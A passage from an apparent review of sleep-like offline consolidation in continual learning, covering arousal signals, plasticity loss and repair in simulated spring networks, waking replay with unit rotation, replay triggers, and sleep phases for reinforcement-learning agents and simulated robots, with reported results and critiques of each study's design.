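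Osman and colleagues compare the release of neuromodulators to annealing, in which a system starts in a disordered state and gradually settles. After a surprise, a burst of arousal would free the network from its current memory, and as the burst faded, the network could settle into a state that suits the new situation. This resembles the network reset theory of noradrenaline, except that the network's old memories remain in its weights throughout.

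Relying more on new input can reduce accuracy, even in a changing world. *The Arousal-Regulated Filter* describes a related model that tracks a changing quantity by combining its own prediction with new observations, and arousal increases the weight on the observations. When the model's assumptions about the world were right, accuracy was highest at intermediate arousal, because too little made it slow to correct errors and too much made it follow noise. When the assumptions were wrong and the quantity was unpredictable, more arousal always helped. The best arousal level was lower when the observations were noisy.

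These models describe activity, not learning a series of tasks. Osman and colleagues reproduce the effects of arousal on neural activity and cognition, and tracking a quantity accurately requires no memory of earlier tasks. A switch could still help retention indirectly by keeping learning and replay apart, but only if the network also changes its weights usefully during replay.

### Combining arousal with sleep

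None of these studies combines its arousal signal with a sleep phase. Trappe's Phasor Agents come closest among the systems described so far, because they have both a global learning signal and sleep stages. However, the experiments on them did not test whether varying arousal improves retention.

The switching model suggests that a network could combine the two by using a low r while it learns from input, then a high r with noise in place of the input and a local learning rule, as in spontaneous replay. Changing r during sleep might also affect which memories the network replays, much as the age of replayed memories varied with pupil size in sleeping mice. To test this, researchers could compare a sleep phase that alternates between two levels of r with one of the same length at a constant level. There would be little reason to expect better retention unless the alternation made the network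 replay older memories more often.

An arousal signal could also help determine when an agent sleeps. The uncertainty that raises gain in NGM-SGD and the disagreement that raises the learning rate in the bandit agent both increase when the input is something the network has not yet learned. Either could trigger replay, although an agent may be wrong to stop taking in new information just when something surprising happens.

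## Does a learner have to stop in order to consolidate?

A learner does not always have to stop, but it has to keep consolidation from interfering with its current task. An offline phase prevents interference by separating the two in time. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether that separation is necessary, and their results seem to conflict. In one, networks of springs learned better when they repaired themselves with all tasks switched off, but repairing during learning was worse than not repairing at all. In the other, a neural network replayed old examples while it kept learning, and did at least as well as similar networks that had an offline phase.

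### Springs that run out of room to learn

Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz (2026), in *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?*, asked whether learning alone can create a need for sleep, even in a nonbiological system. They simulated 50 networks, each with 128 nodes joined by about 360 springs, or bonds. In each task, a force applied across an input bond must produce a tension in an output bond of −0.4 times that force, give or take 0.1.

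The networks learn by changing the stiffness of their bonds:

1. The simulation applies the force to the input bond, which creates some tension in every bond.
2. It removes that force and applies another to the output bond, equal to the remaining error.
3. Each bond changes its stiffness in proportion to the product of its tensions in steps 1 and 2.

A bond therefore changes only if both forces reach it, and it needs no information about the rest of the network.

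Each network learned three tasks and then went through 23 more training periods of 400 steps. Nine of these introduced a new task and the others repeated earlier ones. As training went on, fewer networks learned each new task. More networks learned the later tasks when trained on each one directly after the first three, so difficulty alone does not explain the decline. Earlier learning had made the networks less able to learn. This loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting.

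### A fixed budget for learning

The explanation depends on how a bond shares a load with its surroundings. If a force pulls the two ends of a bond apart, the bond carries part of the load and the rest of the network carries the remainder. The bond's share is its dominance:

f = k / (k + k_env)

Here k is the bond's stiffness and k_env is the stiffness of the rest of the network between the same two points. A bond carries almost the whole load when f is near 1 and almost none when f is near 0.

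At both extremes, a small relative change in the bond's stiffness has little effect on any task. The largest effect it can have is proportional to f(1 − f), which is 0.25 when f is 0.5 but only 0.09 when f is 0.9 or 0.1. Elmeligy and colleagues add these values over all bonds to get the network's learning capacity, C. They also define polarization, P, which measures how unequal the dominances are:

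C = Σ f(1 − f)

P = Σ (f − f̄)², where f̄ is the average dominance

The sum of all the dominances depends only on how the network is connected, so learning can shift dominance between bonds but cannot create it. If there are N bonds and their dominances add up to n, then C = n − Σf² and P = Σf² − n²/N. Adding them gives

C + P = n − n²/N

which is constant. Any rise in polarization therefore reduces learning capacity by the same amount.

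Four springs in two separate pairs are enough to show this. Each pair holds a movable node between two fixed walls, so the dominance of each spring is its share of the pair's total stiffness.

| Stiffnesses in each pair | Dominances | C | P | C + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

In the simulations, training raised polarization by pushing some bonds towards 1 and others towards 0, though the law does not require learning to do this. Networks with more capacity left when a new task arrived were also more likely to learn it. After adjusting for differences between networks, the task's position in the sequence and whether the network had repair phases, an extra tenth of the total budget was associated with a chance of success about 12 percentage points higher.

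Elmeligy and colleagues call P the network's sleep pressure and compare its rise to the saturation of synapses in the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. The law covers networks of springs, resistors or pipes that respond linearly and have fixed connections. Most artificial neural networks are nonlinear, so the law does not apply to them directly.

### Why repair goes wrong during a task

A network can restore capacity by weakening bonds with above-average dominance and strengthening those below average. Each small repair step changes the logarithm of a bond's stiffness by ε(f̄ − f), where f is the bond's dominance, f̄ is the average dominance, and ε sets the strength of the repair.

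A bond's dominance depends on the whole network, so Elmeligy and colleagues measure it by shaking the network. Each bond of stiffness k produces a random force with variance ϑk, where ϑ sets the strength of the shaking. If e is the amount by which a bond stretches, the average of ke²/ϑ equals its dominance. In the pair of springs with stiffnesses 9 and 1, setting ϑ to 1 gives the node a random force with variance 10. The node moves by a tenth of the force, so its displacement has a variance of 0.1. The averages are then 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which match the springs' dominances.

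If a task is running at the same time, it stretches the bonds too, and the average reading becomes

f + k(e_task)²/ϑ

where e_task is the stretch that the task causes. The extra term is never negative, so the task can only make a bond look more dominant than it is. Suppose the average dominance is 0.5 and a bond has a dominance of 0.4, so that repair should strengthen it. If the task adds 0.3, the bond reads 0.7 and repair weakens it instead. The error is largest for the bonds that carry the most load for the current task.

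Elmeligy and colleagues accept that a learner able to separate the task's effect from the shaking would not need to stop. A simple method may be enough. Because the random forces average to zero and the effect of a steady task does not, a bond could keep a running average of its stretch and subtract it before calculating the energy. The simulated bonds did not do this, so the experiments show that these bonds need a pause in the task to measure themselves, which may not be true of every physical learner.

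### Repair in fifty networks

The main score weighted the current task by half and the task from each of the two preceding training periods by a quarter. Without repair, the score fell as training continued. A repair phase after each training period, with the tasks switched off, kept it higher.

Elmeligy and colleagues tried six doses of repair, and an intermediate one gave the best average score. Smaller doses restored less capacity, while larger ones erased more of what the network had learned, because the repair rule takes no account of earlier tasks. Still, in 49 of the 50 networks, repair guided by the dominance readings scored higher than letting all the stiffnesses drift back towards their starting value, with the total amount of change matched.

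Repair lowered the score when training only repeated the first three tasks. It helped in every version that introduced new tasks, and it helped most when new tasks made up about 40% of the training periods. If nothing new arrives, extra capacity has little use, but repair still harms performance on old tasks.

In a shorter sequence of 12 training periods, networks that missed the last three or six repair phases then needed more repair than networks that had missed none to bring C to 75% of the budget. This rebound made up for about 75% of the missed repair after three omissions and 52% after six. Sleep-deprived animals also recover only part of the sleep they lose.

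The timing test compared repair during learning with repair afterwards, using the same number of readings and the same nominal dose. Repair during learning did much worse, and in every network it scored below learning with no repair. Applying the random forces without repair made little difference, so they did not cause the poor scores.

Part of the repair could still take place during learning. A task can only raise a bond's reading, so a bond with a below-average reading during a task really is below average and can safely be strengthened. Networks that strengthened bonds during learning and weakened them offline did about as well as networks that did all their repair offline. All 50 networks scored lower when they weakened bonds during learning and strengthened them offline.

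These results are better evidence about the ability to learn than about retention. The score ignores every task last trained more than two periods earlier, so a network could forget all of those without lowering its score. The networks also did not develop sleep by themselves. An outside program switched off the tasks, started the repair and set its dose, and the 75% target was chosen in advance.

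Trappe found a similar advantage for going offline in networks of oscillating units whose total connection strength had to stay under a fixed limit. Networks that learned only while awake scored 0.55, because faster learning broke the limit. Networks that made small changes while awake and completed them in an NREM-like phase scored 0.92. But without added controls, the units ended up oscillating in step during sleep in 92.8% of runs, which destroys the timing differences that carry the memories. The controls reduced this to 4.4%.

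### Replaying into units at rest

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, trained a network that has no offline phase. It has hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, and for each image only the 10% of units with the strongest input in each layer stay active. It learns by a local rule instead of ordinary gradient descent. While it trains on 16 new images at a time, it also replays 16 from a store of 1,000. Two rules keep the replay apart from the current input:

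- Isolation restricts where replay can act. Replay may change a connection between hidden units only if the sending unit or the receiving unit is inactive for all 16 new images.
- Rotation creates more inactive units. Every hidden unit that was active for one batch has to sit out the next.

Suppose a layer has four units, the two with the strongest input stay active, and a new image gives them inputs of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. The layer's output is (3, 2, 0, 0). If replay changes the connections into the third unit so that its input for this image rises to 1.8, the output stays the same because 1.8 is below 2. At 2.2, the third unit would replace the second and change the network's answer. If the third unit is held inactive for this batch, its input can rise by any amount without changing the answer. Connections out of an inactive unit can also change freely, because the unit's output is zero.

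Without rotation, only 20% to 30% of the units that a replayed batch activated were idle for the new images. Rotation raised this to about 53%. But rotation also makes the network process each new batch without the units it used for the last one. On ordinary MNIST, with all ten digits shuffled together, this lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 94.1%.

Methods such as OWM and EWC protect old tasks from new learning, whereas isolation protects the processing of new input from replay. Zhang and colleagues also tried the opposite of isolation, blocking new learning from connections that replay had just used. Accuracy on split MNIST fell from 91.6% to 79.4%, though this was only one way to build a network that protects old tasks.

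### How waking replay compares with an offline night

The offline version, which Zhang and colleagues call a night, trains on 20 batches of 256 stored images after each pass through a task's data. It does no replay in between. The table gives final class-incremental accuracy on split MNIST in per cent, with a store of 1,000 images in every case except the last:

| Method | Five passes per task | One pass per task |
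|---|---|---|
| Waking replay with isolation and rotation | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| Offline night, same network | 89.0 | 76.9 |
| Offline night, its preferred smaller network | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| ER | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| DER++ | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| DER++ with small, frequent batches | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| No replay | 19.4 | 18.1 |

Waking replay scored higher than the night in both columns, but with five passes the difference was not reliable. On a second held-out set of images, the same network scored 91.5% with nights and 91.8% with waking replay. DER++, which trains by ordinary gradient descent, matched waking replay under its usual schedule and scored 1.5 points higher when it used the same small batches. With one pass, waking replay beat DER++ by about 1.6 points.

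The results also depended on how many images were stored. With 200 images, waking replay reached 83.0%, compared with 82.7% for night-time consolidation on its smaller network and 77.1% for DER++. With 5,000, DER++ led by 95.7% to 93.8%.

Waking replay made 16,885 updates, about 35 times as many as the 480 made at night. It also replayed about 2.2 times as many images and took six times as long to train. The number of images does not explain waking replay's lead, because a version that replayed eight images at a time still reached 91.1% with almost the same total number of images as the night. The number of updates might explain it. Zhang and colleagues tried nights of 20 and 40 batches, while waking replay made about 675 updates in each pass through the data. Testing a night with hundreds of small updates would show how much of the difference comes from going offline.

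In the earlier comparison, however, SIESTA replayed in blocks and beat REMIND, which replayed with every new image. SIESTA changes only the output weights of the current class while awake, so its waking phase does little damage. Zhang and colleagues' network changes all its layers while awake, so each sleep has to repair the damage from a whole pass of unprotected learning. An offline phase may therefore work best for a learner that changes very little between sleeps.

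### What happens before the night arrives

Zhang and colleagues also measured the stability gap, defined here as the fall in accuracy on earlier tasks from just before a task switch to its lowest point in the next 1,000 batches. The other columns show accuracy on each new batch before the network trained on it, and how often a replay update changed the network's answer on the current images:

| Version | Stability gap (points) | Accuracy on incoming images (%) | Answers changed per replay update (%) |
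|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and rotation | 1.5 | 97.7 | 0.33 |
| Rotation only | 2.3 | 97.8 | 0.62 |
| Isolation only | 16.9 | 97.6 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 15.9 | 95.9 | 4.39 |
| Offline night | 38.4 | 87.6 | not applicable |
| DER++ with small, frequent batches | 2.0 | 97.0 | not reported |

The offline network had a gap of 38.4 points because it only began to recover lost performance in its night phase. Stability gaps also occur outside image recognition. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four algorithms that learn from rewards, and each lost much of its skill at an earlier task after at least one task switch, even when it kept its stored experience.

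DER++ had a gap of only 2.0 points without resting any units, so frequent replay alone can remove most of the gap in a network trained by gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues' local learning rule seems to need rotation as well, since replay with every batch but no rotation still left a gap of about 16 points.

Rotation also accounts for most of the gain in final accuracy. The network reached 85.4% with neither rule, 88.0% with isolation, 91.5% with rotation and 91.6% with both. Resting randomly chosen units gave 91.1%, so changing which units are active matters more than resting the most recently active ones. Isolation mainly steadies the network's answers on new images. When each replay batch had only two images, all six runs with isolation stayed above 75%, while three of the six without it ended below 60%, two of them at chance.

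Another version, which halved the activity of recently used units instead of silencing them, reached 89.9% accuracy on split MNIST but only 84.6% on shuffled MNIST. Zhang and colleagues compare this result to Driessen and colleagues' finding that alternating silence relieved sleep pressure in awake mice while a steady reduction in firing did not. The resemblance is suggestive, but the mouse experiment measured slow waves in later sleep and the network experiment measured accuracy.

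The results on photographs were weaker. On a greyscale version of split CIFAR-10, waking replay reached 28.4%, ahead of the offline night (25.1%) and ER (24.6%) but behind DER++ (30.7%) and ER-ACE (31.6%). When the network received features from fixed filters instead of raw pixels, waking replay reached 42.3%, against 34.0% for the offline night and 42.8% for ER. On split CIFAR-100, waking replay was barely above chance. The low scores are partly due to the networks having no convolutional layers. Waking replay's advantage over the offline night is clearer than any advantage over ordinary rehearsal.

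Rotation also helped a network that learned by gradient descent instead of the local rule. The network was the same size and also kept 10% of its units active. Rotation raised its accuracy from 91.7% to 92.2% with five passes, and from 89.3% to 92.7% with one. Isolation without rotation lowered the five-pass accuracy to 84.7%, presumably because it left too few connections for replay to change.

### What should start a replay?

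Replay with every batch takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three triggers that make replay less frequent. A clock starts replay at fixed intervals. A surprise trigger starts it when the error on new images exceeds a threshold. The third trigger uses sleep pressure, which rises in each unit with the share of images for which it is active, so a unit that responds to 8 of 16 images gains 0.5. When the average pressure of the currently inactive units passes a threshold, a burst of replay begins. The pressure of those units then returns to zero, and the others keep theirs until they have rested.

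| Schedule | Replay batches, as a share of the full schedule | Accuracy on split MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With every new batch | 100% | 91.6 |
| With every second batch | 50% | 91.2 |
| Bursts triggered by pressure | about 33% | 88.6 |
| Bursts of 16 on a clock, every 128 batches | 12.5% | 80.5 |
| Evenly spaced | 12.5% | 78.5 |
| Triggered by surprise | none | 18.8 |

The pressure-based schedule scored eight points higher than the clocked bursts, but it used more than twice as much replay. Its score lies between those of regular schedules with 12.5% and 50% of the full amount, about where a regular schedule with the same amount of replay might fall. These results show that a network can time its own replay reasonably well, but not that timing by pressure works better than timing by a clock. Testing a clocked schedule with a third of the full amount would settle whether it does.

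The surprise trigger failed because the network's error on the new images never rose high enough to start a replay. In an earlier version of the network with 5% of units active, the trigger fired occasionally but still did poorly. More fundamentally, error on new images measures how well the network is learning the new task, but replay is needed to repair memory of old tasks. As a network learns to tell 8 from 9, its error on incoming images falls even if it is forgetting the other eight digits. Pressure at least keeps rising as long as the network is in use.

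Surprise was more useful for other decisions, such as when to start an offline night. Nights were best timed when novelty triggered them. Zhang and colleagues also used novelty to switch rotation on and off, by comparing a fast average of recent error with a slow one. If the slow average is 0.02 and a new task pushes the fast average to 0.05, the ratio of 2.5 exceeds a threshold of 1.5 and rotation starts. A fixed threshold on the error itself did not work across datasets, because an error that is high for two easy digits is normal for ten classes of photographs. The network did about as well as with constant rotation when rotation stayed on for long stretches after each trigger, but accuracy on split MNIST fell to 87.5% when rotation could switch with every batch.

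A system can also use surprise to choose what to store. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, used a pretrained image network with frozen weights and measured surprise as the error of a small predictor trained on its features. The system learned 1,000 ImageNet classes in 50 groups, slept at regular intervals, and trained only an output layer on stored features. Accuracy on the five oldest groups was 65.8% without replay and 83.5% with sleep, close to the 84.4% of a layer trained on all the classes together. In a separate set of runs, storing only surprising examples halved the memory without reducing accuracy (84.2%, against 83.7% for storing everything). Each figure comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues also tried storing only surprising examples and found no benefit, so the method may depend on having good features to begin with.

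The choice of examples to replay mattered more than the surprise rule in Mouchon's tests. When sleep replayed only the last five groups, accuracy on the oldest groups fell to 41.2%, well below the score with no replay. A well-timed sleep phase can therefore do harm if it strengthens only recent learning. Mouchon's second system, which answers questions about images, instead sleeps when its fast memory is full.

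The spring networks suggest starting repair when polarization reaches a set level, which nobody has yet tested. Elmeligy and colleagues used a fixed schedule, although repair was harmful when nothing new had arrived. A polarization trigger would avoid some of that harm, because repeating familiar tasks should raise polarization less. It would also differ from the pressure in Zhang and colleagues' network, which tracks how active the units have been, not how learning has changed the connections.

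### Resting one part at a time

In one of the two main studies, on spring networks, the task interferes with consolidation by distorting the measurements that guide repair. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, replay would interfere with the task by disturbing the network's processing of new images. Both problems arise because consolidation and the current task use the same parts at the same time, and having them use different parts can solve either one.

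Elmeligy and colleagues note that if parts of a large network that were not involved in the task repaired themselves while other parts worked, the whole network would not need to be quiet. Their equation for the biased reading supports this, since a bond that the task hardly stretches gives a nearly correct reading. Rotation does something similar in the neural network by freeing different units at different times. The spring study therefore shows that a bond should not weaken itself while it is working, but not that all bonds must rest at the same time.

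Tasks can also occupy separate regions in other physical networks. Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025), in *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, simulated networks of adjustable resistors that learned to produce a given voltage at one place in response to a voltage at another. With ordinary training, learning a second task raised the error on the first to about its untrained level. The researchers then skipped any resistor adjustment whose training signal was below a threshold. Signals weaken with distance, so each task altered only the resistors near its own inputs and outputs. The combined error on both tasks fell by up to a factor of 100, and training changed only 15% to 20% of the resistors.

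This worked without any offline phase, but the networks did slightly worse on each task when it was new, they needed spare resistors, and the tasks had to be in different places. The longest sequence had three tasks. Tasks that conflict over the same resistors are harder to separate, and *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found that networks that adapted more strongly to a conflicting task generally forgot more of the old one. A network that keeps using fresh regions will eventually run out of them, and would then need something like Elmeligy and colleagues' repair.

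Nobody has tried repairing a spring network one region at a time. An experiment could allow repair only in the bonds that the current task stretches least, change tasks so that every region gets a turn, and compare the result with offline repair at the same dose. Regional repair might not work as well, because total dominance is fixed, so weakening a bond in a resting region raises the dominance of others, including some in the region the task is using. The waking-replay experiments used at most ten tasks and did not measure the slow loss of learning capacity that made the springs need repair, so this test should run for many more tasks and score the network on all of them.

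A learner can also consolidate both while awake and offline. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) treats both as normal parts of continual learning. When Zhang and colleagues added an offline phase to their waking replay, accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, which suggests that this phase adds little once replay runs continuously.

Resting parts of a network in turn will be harder in larger networks. A unit is idle only if it is inactive for every image in the current batch. If a random 10% of units were active for each image, a batch of 16 would leave about 19% (0.9¹⁶) idle. The measured share was 51% to 83%, because units specialise and each batch came from a single task, but larger and more varied batches would reduce it. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so a weight is free to change only if its unit is inactive at every position. Some forms of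 normalisation rescale each unit's activity using that of other units, so a change in an idle unit could also affect the active ones.

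## Does sleep help agents that act, such as robots?

A sleep phase has helped simulated agents keep some of their old skills, but it has often weakened new learning or required much more computing time. Researchers have tried it on simulated robot arms, in a surgery simulator and in a strategy video game. None of these projects tested a sleep phase on a physical robot.

### Why acting makes forgetting harder to prevent

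An agent that learns from rewards collects its own training data, whereas an image classifier receives the same data whatever it has learned so far. The agent's policy, usually a network that turns observations into actions, therefore affects what it can learn next.

*Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) describes tasks in CARLA, a driving simulator. Some rewarded the agent for driving in the correct lane and others for driving in the opposite one, but every drive started in the correct lane. An agent that had learned to stay there explored too little to discover that the opposite lane was now rewarded. Old learning can therefore hinder new learning by limiting the data the agent collects, even when the network has plenty of spare capacity.

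Old data are also less useful to an agent than to an image classifier. A stored photograph of a cat remains a correct example of a cat, but a record of an agent's action shows only what followed that action. If the old environment is gone, the agent can't find out what would have followed a different one.

Generating old experience is also harder because behaviour unfolds over many steps. According to *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), earlier generators built each step from the one before, so their errors accumulated. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, only about 37% of 100-step sequences would contain no error. The paper's generator instead produces each moment from its position in the sequence. It had the highest average success rate among continual-learning methods on Continual World, a series of simulated robot tasks. The method adds the generated data to the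 current task's data, without a sleep phase.

Finally, a robot may need an old skill before its next sleep. If it lost old skills between sleeps, as Zhang and colleagues' offline network did, it would fail at jobs that need them.

### Sleeping on generated experience

The first sleep-like designs for these agents relied on generative replay. *Generative Memory for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed a design based on memory transfer in the brain. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) described a full sleep-wake cycle in which the agent learns a task while awake, stores examples in a short-term buffer, and sleeps whenever the buffer is full. During sleep, a long-term model trains on the buffer together with generated examples of earlier tasks. The review *Learning offline* (2021) still found very few uses of generative replay in reinforcement learning.

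Sur, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent*, built a more elaborate version for the strategy game StarCraft II. It has two policies:

1. While the agent is awake, one policy learns the current task by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a buffer stores its experiences.
2. During sleep, a second policy learns to imitate the first on those experiences. It also trains on generated examples of earlier tasks, which its own previous version labels with actions. These examples are single situations, so errors don't build up along a sequence.
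3. When the next task begins, the second policy chooses more than 80% of the agent's actions. Its share falls below 20% by halfway through the wake phase.

The last step addresses the exploration problem, since an agent that starts with its old skills may find rewards sooner than one that starts by acting randomly.

Sur and colleagues used six small games in which the agent collected minerals or fought battles. One test presented each game once, and the other alternated between two games. Final reward is measured relative to the reward of an agent trained on each game alone until it stopped improving. The retention score, called performance maintenance, is negative when the agent forgets.

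| Agent | Six games: reward | Six games: retention | Two games: reward | Two games: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep | 0.64 | −3.41 | 0.90 | −8.99 |
| Sleep at fixed times | 0.80 | −3.05 | 0.82 | −6.13 |
| Sleep when the input changes | 0.72 | −2.23 | 0.78 | −5.00 |
| Sleep at fixed times, compressed storage | 0.56 | −0.15 | 0.53 | −0.56 |

Sleep raised the final reward with six games but lowered it with two. It improved the retention score in both tests, but this is weak evidence because scores in the two-game test varied by about seven points either way. The agent with compressed storage forgot the least, apparently because it had learned the least. Sleep also made training take about 2.6 times as long.

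The agent in the third row decided when to sleep by comparing features of its recent and earlier observations. Compared with fixed sleep times, this shortened training by 7% to 12% and slightly improved retention, but lowered the final reward in both tests. Unlike the agent without sleep, the sleeping agents also had stored examples, a generator and guidance from the second policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sleep.

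### STELLAR: replay, protected weights and neuromodulation

HRL Laboratories developed STELLAR between 2018 and 2022 for Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The design included sleep-based memory consolidation and several forms of neuromodulation. But its replay ran alongside new learning, which made the replay closer to waking generative replay than to a sleep phase.

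The replay came from a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next and can therefore generate imagined experience. In one experiment, the system learned three Atari games in sequence. Adding imagined experience to the training clearly preserved the world model's predictions for earlier games. It also improved the performance of the policy that played the games on the first game, but made no significant difference on the third, and the policy scored almost nothing on the second with or without replay. Preserving the world model's predictions therefore does not guarantee that the agent remembers how to play.

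In the first driving test, which had five variants of one task, replay and weight protection together improved the retention score from −12.28 to −3.03. But the agent learned less, as its performance relative to a single-task agent fell from 1.08 to 0.86. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, the system learned 18 task variants. Over 100 task sequences, its retention score was −9.39, compared with −33.51 for the same kind of network without the added components, and it learned new tasks at least as well. However, the MiniGrid version replayed stored experience because the world model couldn't learn the puzzles' abrupt changes.

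Pilly tested parts of the system by removing them. Its weight protection works like EWC but aims to preserve the overall distribution of a layer's outputs instead of the output for each example. Without it, the MiniGrid retention score fell from −5.18 to −40.98 in a smaller test with ten task sequences, so stored replay alone gave little or no protection in that setting. In the driving simulator, removing the weight protection did not significantly change retention, and replaying five or ten times as much generated experience seemed to worsen it.

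The evidence for neuromodulation is also mixed. One component added units that could change the sign of other units' activity. Removing it had no significant effect in the driving simulator. In MiniGrid, adding it together with a component that tracked context improved the retention score from −8.96 to −6.55, but the test didn't separate their effects.

STELLAR's results also suggest that an agent should consolidate a task only once it performs the task reasonably well. In MiniGrid, the system consolidated a task only after its performance passed a minimum level. Retention was better when each task's training came in three short blocks than in one long block (−4.32 against −9.39). In the driving simulator, an earlier version without this rule did slightly worse with short blocks than with long ones. Pilly suspects that consolidating half-learned tasks does harm, although the two tests used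 different simulators as well as different rules.

STELLAR used a physical robot, Toyota's Human Support Robot, but only to test neuromodulated attention. The robot had to guess which of four activities a user had in mind, such as eating or reading, and find a suitable object in a classroom. One simulated acetylcholine unit per activity tracked how well guessing that activity was working. A noradrenaline unit became more active after mistakes, and once it passed a threshold it reset the acetylcholine units, much as in the network reset theory. The intended activity could change every 50 trials. Over five runs, the robot chose the wrong activity in 23.8% of trials and took about 13 trials to adjust after a change. The object-recognition network had already finished training, so the test couldn't measure forgetting.

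### Storing a critic instead of a past

*When Robots Sleep* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and Trivedi, 2026) presents a system called Sleeping Robots, which has a true offline phase and doesn't need to generate old experience. One policy has to perform every skill without being told which one a situation requires.

While awake, the robot learns one new skill. In the main experiments it uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. When the skill is complete, the system freezes the critic and stores it with 1,000 situations from the last fifth of training. It doesn't store actions, rewards or the order of the situations.

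A frozen critic partly solves the problem that old records describe only the actions the agent took. During sleep, the current policy proposes an action for each stored situation, and the critic estimates how good that action would have been, even if the robot never tried it. For skill i, the policy reduces the loss

Lᵢ(θ) = −average of Qᵢ(s, π(s)) over the stored situations s

where π is the current policy, θ are its weights and Qᵢ is the frozen critic. If the robot learned from demonstrations instead, there is no critic. The system then stores a frozen copy of the whole policy with about 1,000 observations, and sleep trains the current policy to produce the same actions as the copy. This is close to rehearsal with stored outputs, as in DER++.

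Each stored skill has its own loss, and their gradients may conflict. Adding them up would let the skill with the largest gradient dominate. Sleeping Robots first scales each gradient to length 1, giving ĝᵢ, and then combines them into one direction, g = Σⱼ αⱼĝⱼ. The weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. The system chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log(ĝᵢ · g + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm from failing. The product ĝᵢ · g measures how much a small step against g would reduce the loss for skill i. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the sum is low if any skill makes almost no progress. This follows John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which maximises the product of everyone's gains.

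For example, three skills might have scaled gradients of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their plain average is about (0.47, 0.27). Its dot product with the third gradient is −0.07, so a step in this direction would make the third skill slightly worse. Bargaining gives the third skill a weight of 0.46 and the other two a combined weight of 0.54, which changes the direction to (0.27, 0.37). The dot products are then 0.27 for each of the first two skills and 0.13 for the third, so all three improve. With only two skills, the weights are always equal, so bargaining can differ from averaging the scaled gradients only with three or more.

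Sleeping Robots has two further safeguards. An optional anchor pulls the weights back towards the values they had after the previous sleep, but only if they are still fairly close to those saved after an earlier skill. Homeostatic excitability multiplies each hidden unit's output by a factor that rises when the unit's average activity is below 0.1 and falls when it is above. This is a form of gain but, unlike an arousal signal, it is local to each unit. The factor adjusts both awake and asleep, at a rate ten times higher during sleep.

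### How much the robots kept

The main test used five skills from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned to reach a point, open a door, open a drawer, close a window and press a button, in that order. The table gives the average success rate after training on all five. Pair reliability is the average of the lower success rate in each of six pairs of related skills, so a pair with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1.

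| Method | Final success | Pair reliability | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining while awake | 0.180 | 0.020 | −0.985 |
| EWC | 0.210 | 0.021 | −0.719 |
| Rehearsal of stored experience (CLEAR) | 0.229 | 0.003 | −0.949 |
| Removing gradient conflicts while awake (PCGrad) | 0.237 | 0.016 | +0.046 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.353 | 0.123 | −0.700 |
| Sleeping Robots | 0.578 | 0.245 | −0.280 |
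| Joint training | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0 |

Sleeping Robots did much better than the other continual learners in tests with three random seeds and 100 episodes per skill. Joint training did far better than Sleeping Robots, which shows that a single policy of this kind can learn all five skills. Sleeping Robots had twice the pair reliability of the next-best method, but this was only 0.245, so at least one skill in most pairs was unreliable.

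PCGrad had the best backward transfer, but this is misleading because it had little to forget. Its backward transfer and final success rate together imply that it succeeded only about 20% of the time on a skill it had just learned. The same calculation gives about 80% for Sleeping Robots and 91% for Reset & Distill, so Sleeping Robots seems to give up some new learning to retain more of its earlier skills.

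Reset & Distill also has, in effect, a sleep phase. It trains a new network for each skill, then trains one shared policy offline to imitate all of them. Its second place suggests that offline consolidation helps, but also means that the 22-point lead of Sleeping Robots reflects how it consolidates, not simply that it has a sleep phase.

Bargaining while awake is the closest control for timing because it uses the same frozen critics, stored situations and method of choosing weights. Its final success was 0.180, about the same as with no protection. That result would be strong evidence for separating sleep from learning, but the reported variation for this method is zero on every measure. Three independent training runs are very unlikely to produce that, so the figures may come from a single run.

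Jayasinghe and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using one seed:

| Version | Final success |
|---|---|
| Wake only | 0.204 |
| Sleep with a plain average of gradients | 0.336 |
| No anchor | 0.336 |
| No excitability | 0.410 |
| Excitability off during sleep only | 0.299 |
| Full system | 0.578 |

Every removal reduced success, and sleep with plain averaging still beat no sleep. But turning excitability off only during sleep was worse than removing it entirely, which could mean that the parts depend on one another or that results vary a lot between runs. The full system's score exactly matches its three-seed average, so the comparison may not use the same seed throughout.

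Learning the five skills in reverse order gave an average success rate of 0.501. Adding three more skills to the original five lowered the average to 0.401. Both results come from a single seed, and neither experiment tested competing methods. The skills' success rates add up to 2.9 for the original five-skill robot and 3.2 for the eight-skill robot, so the three extra skills added little to the robot's total ability.

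### Surgical skills and remaining limits

The second benchmark, SurgicAI, simulates suturing with a surgical robot. The policy learned from camera images and 100 demonstrations of each of five steps, from approaching the entry point to pulling the needle through. Sleeping Robots succeeded in 41.0% of attempts, compared with 37.0% for plain sequential training and 51.0% for joint training.

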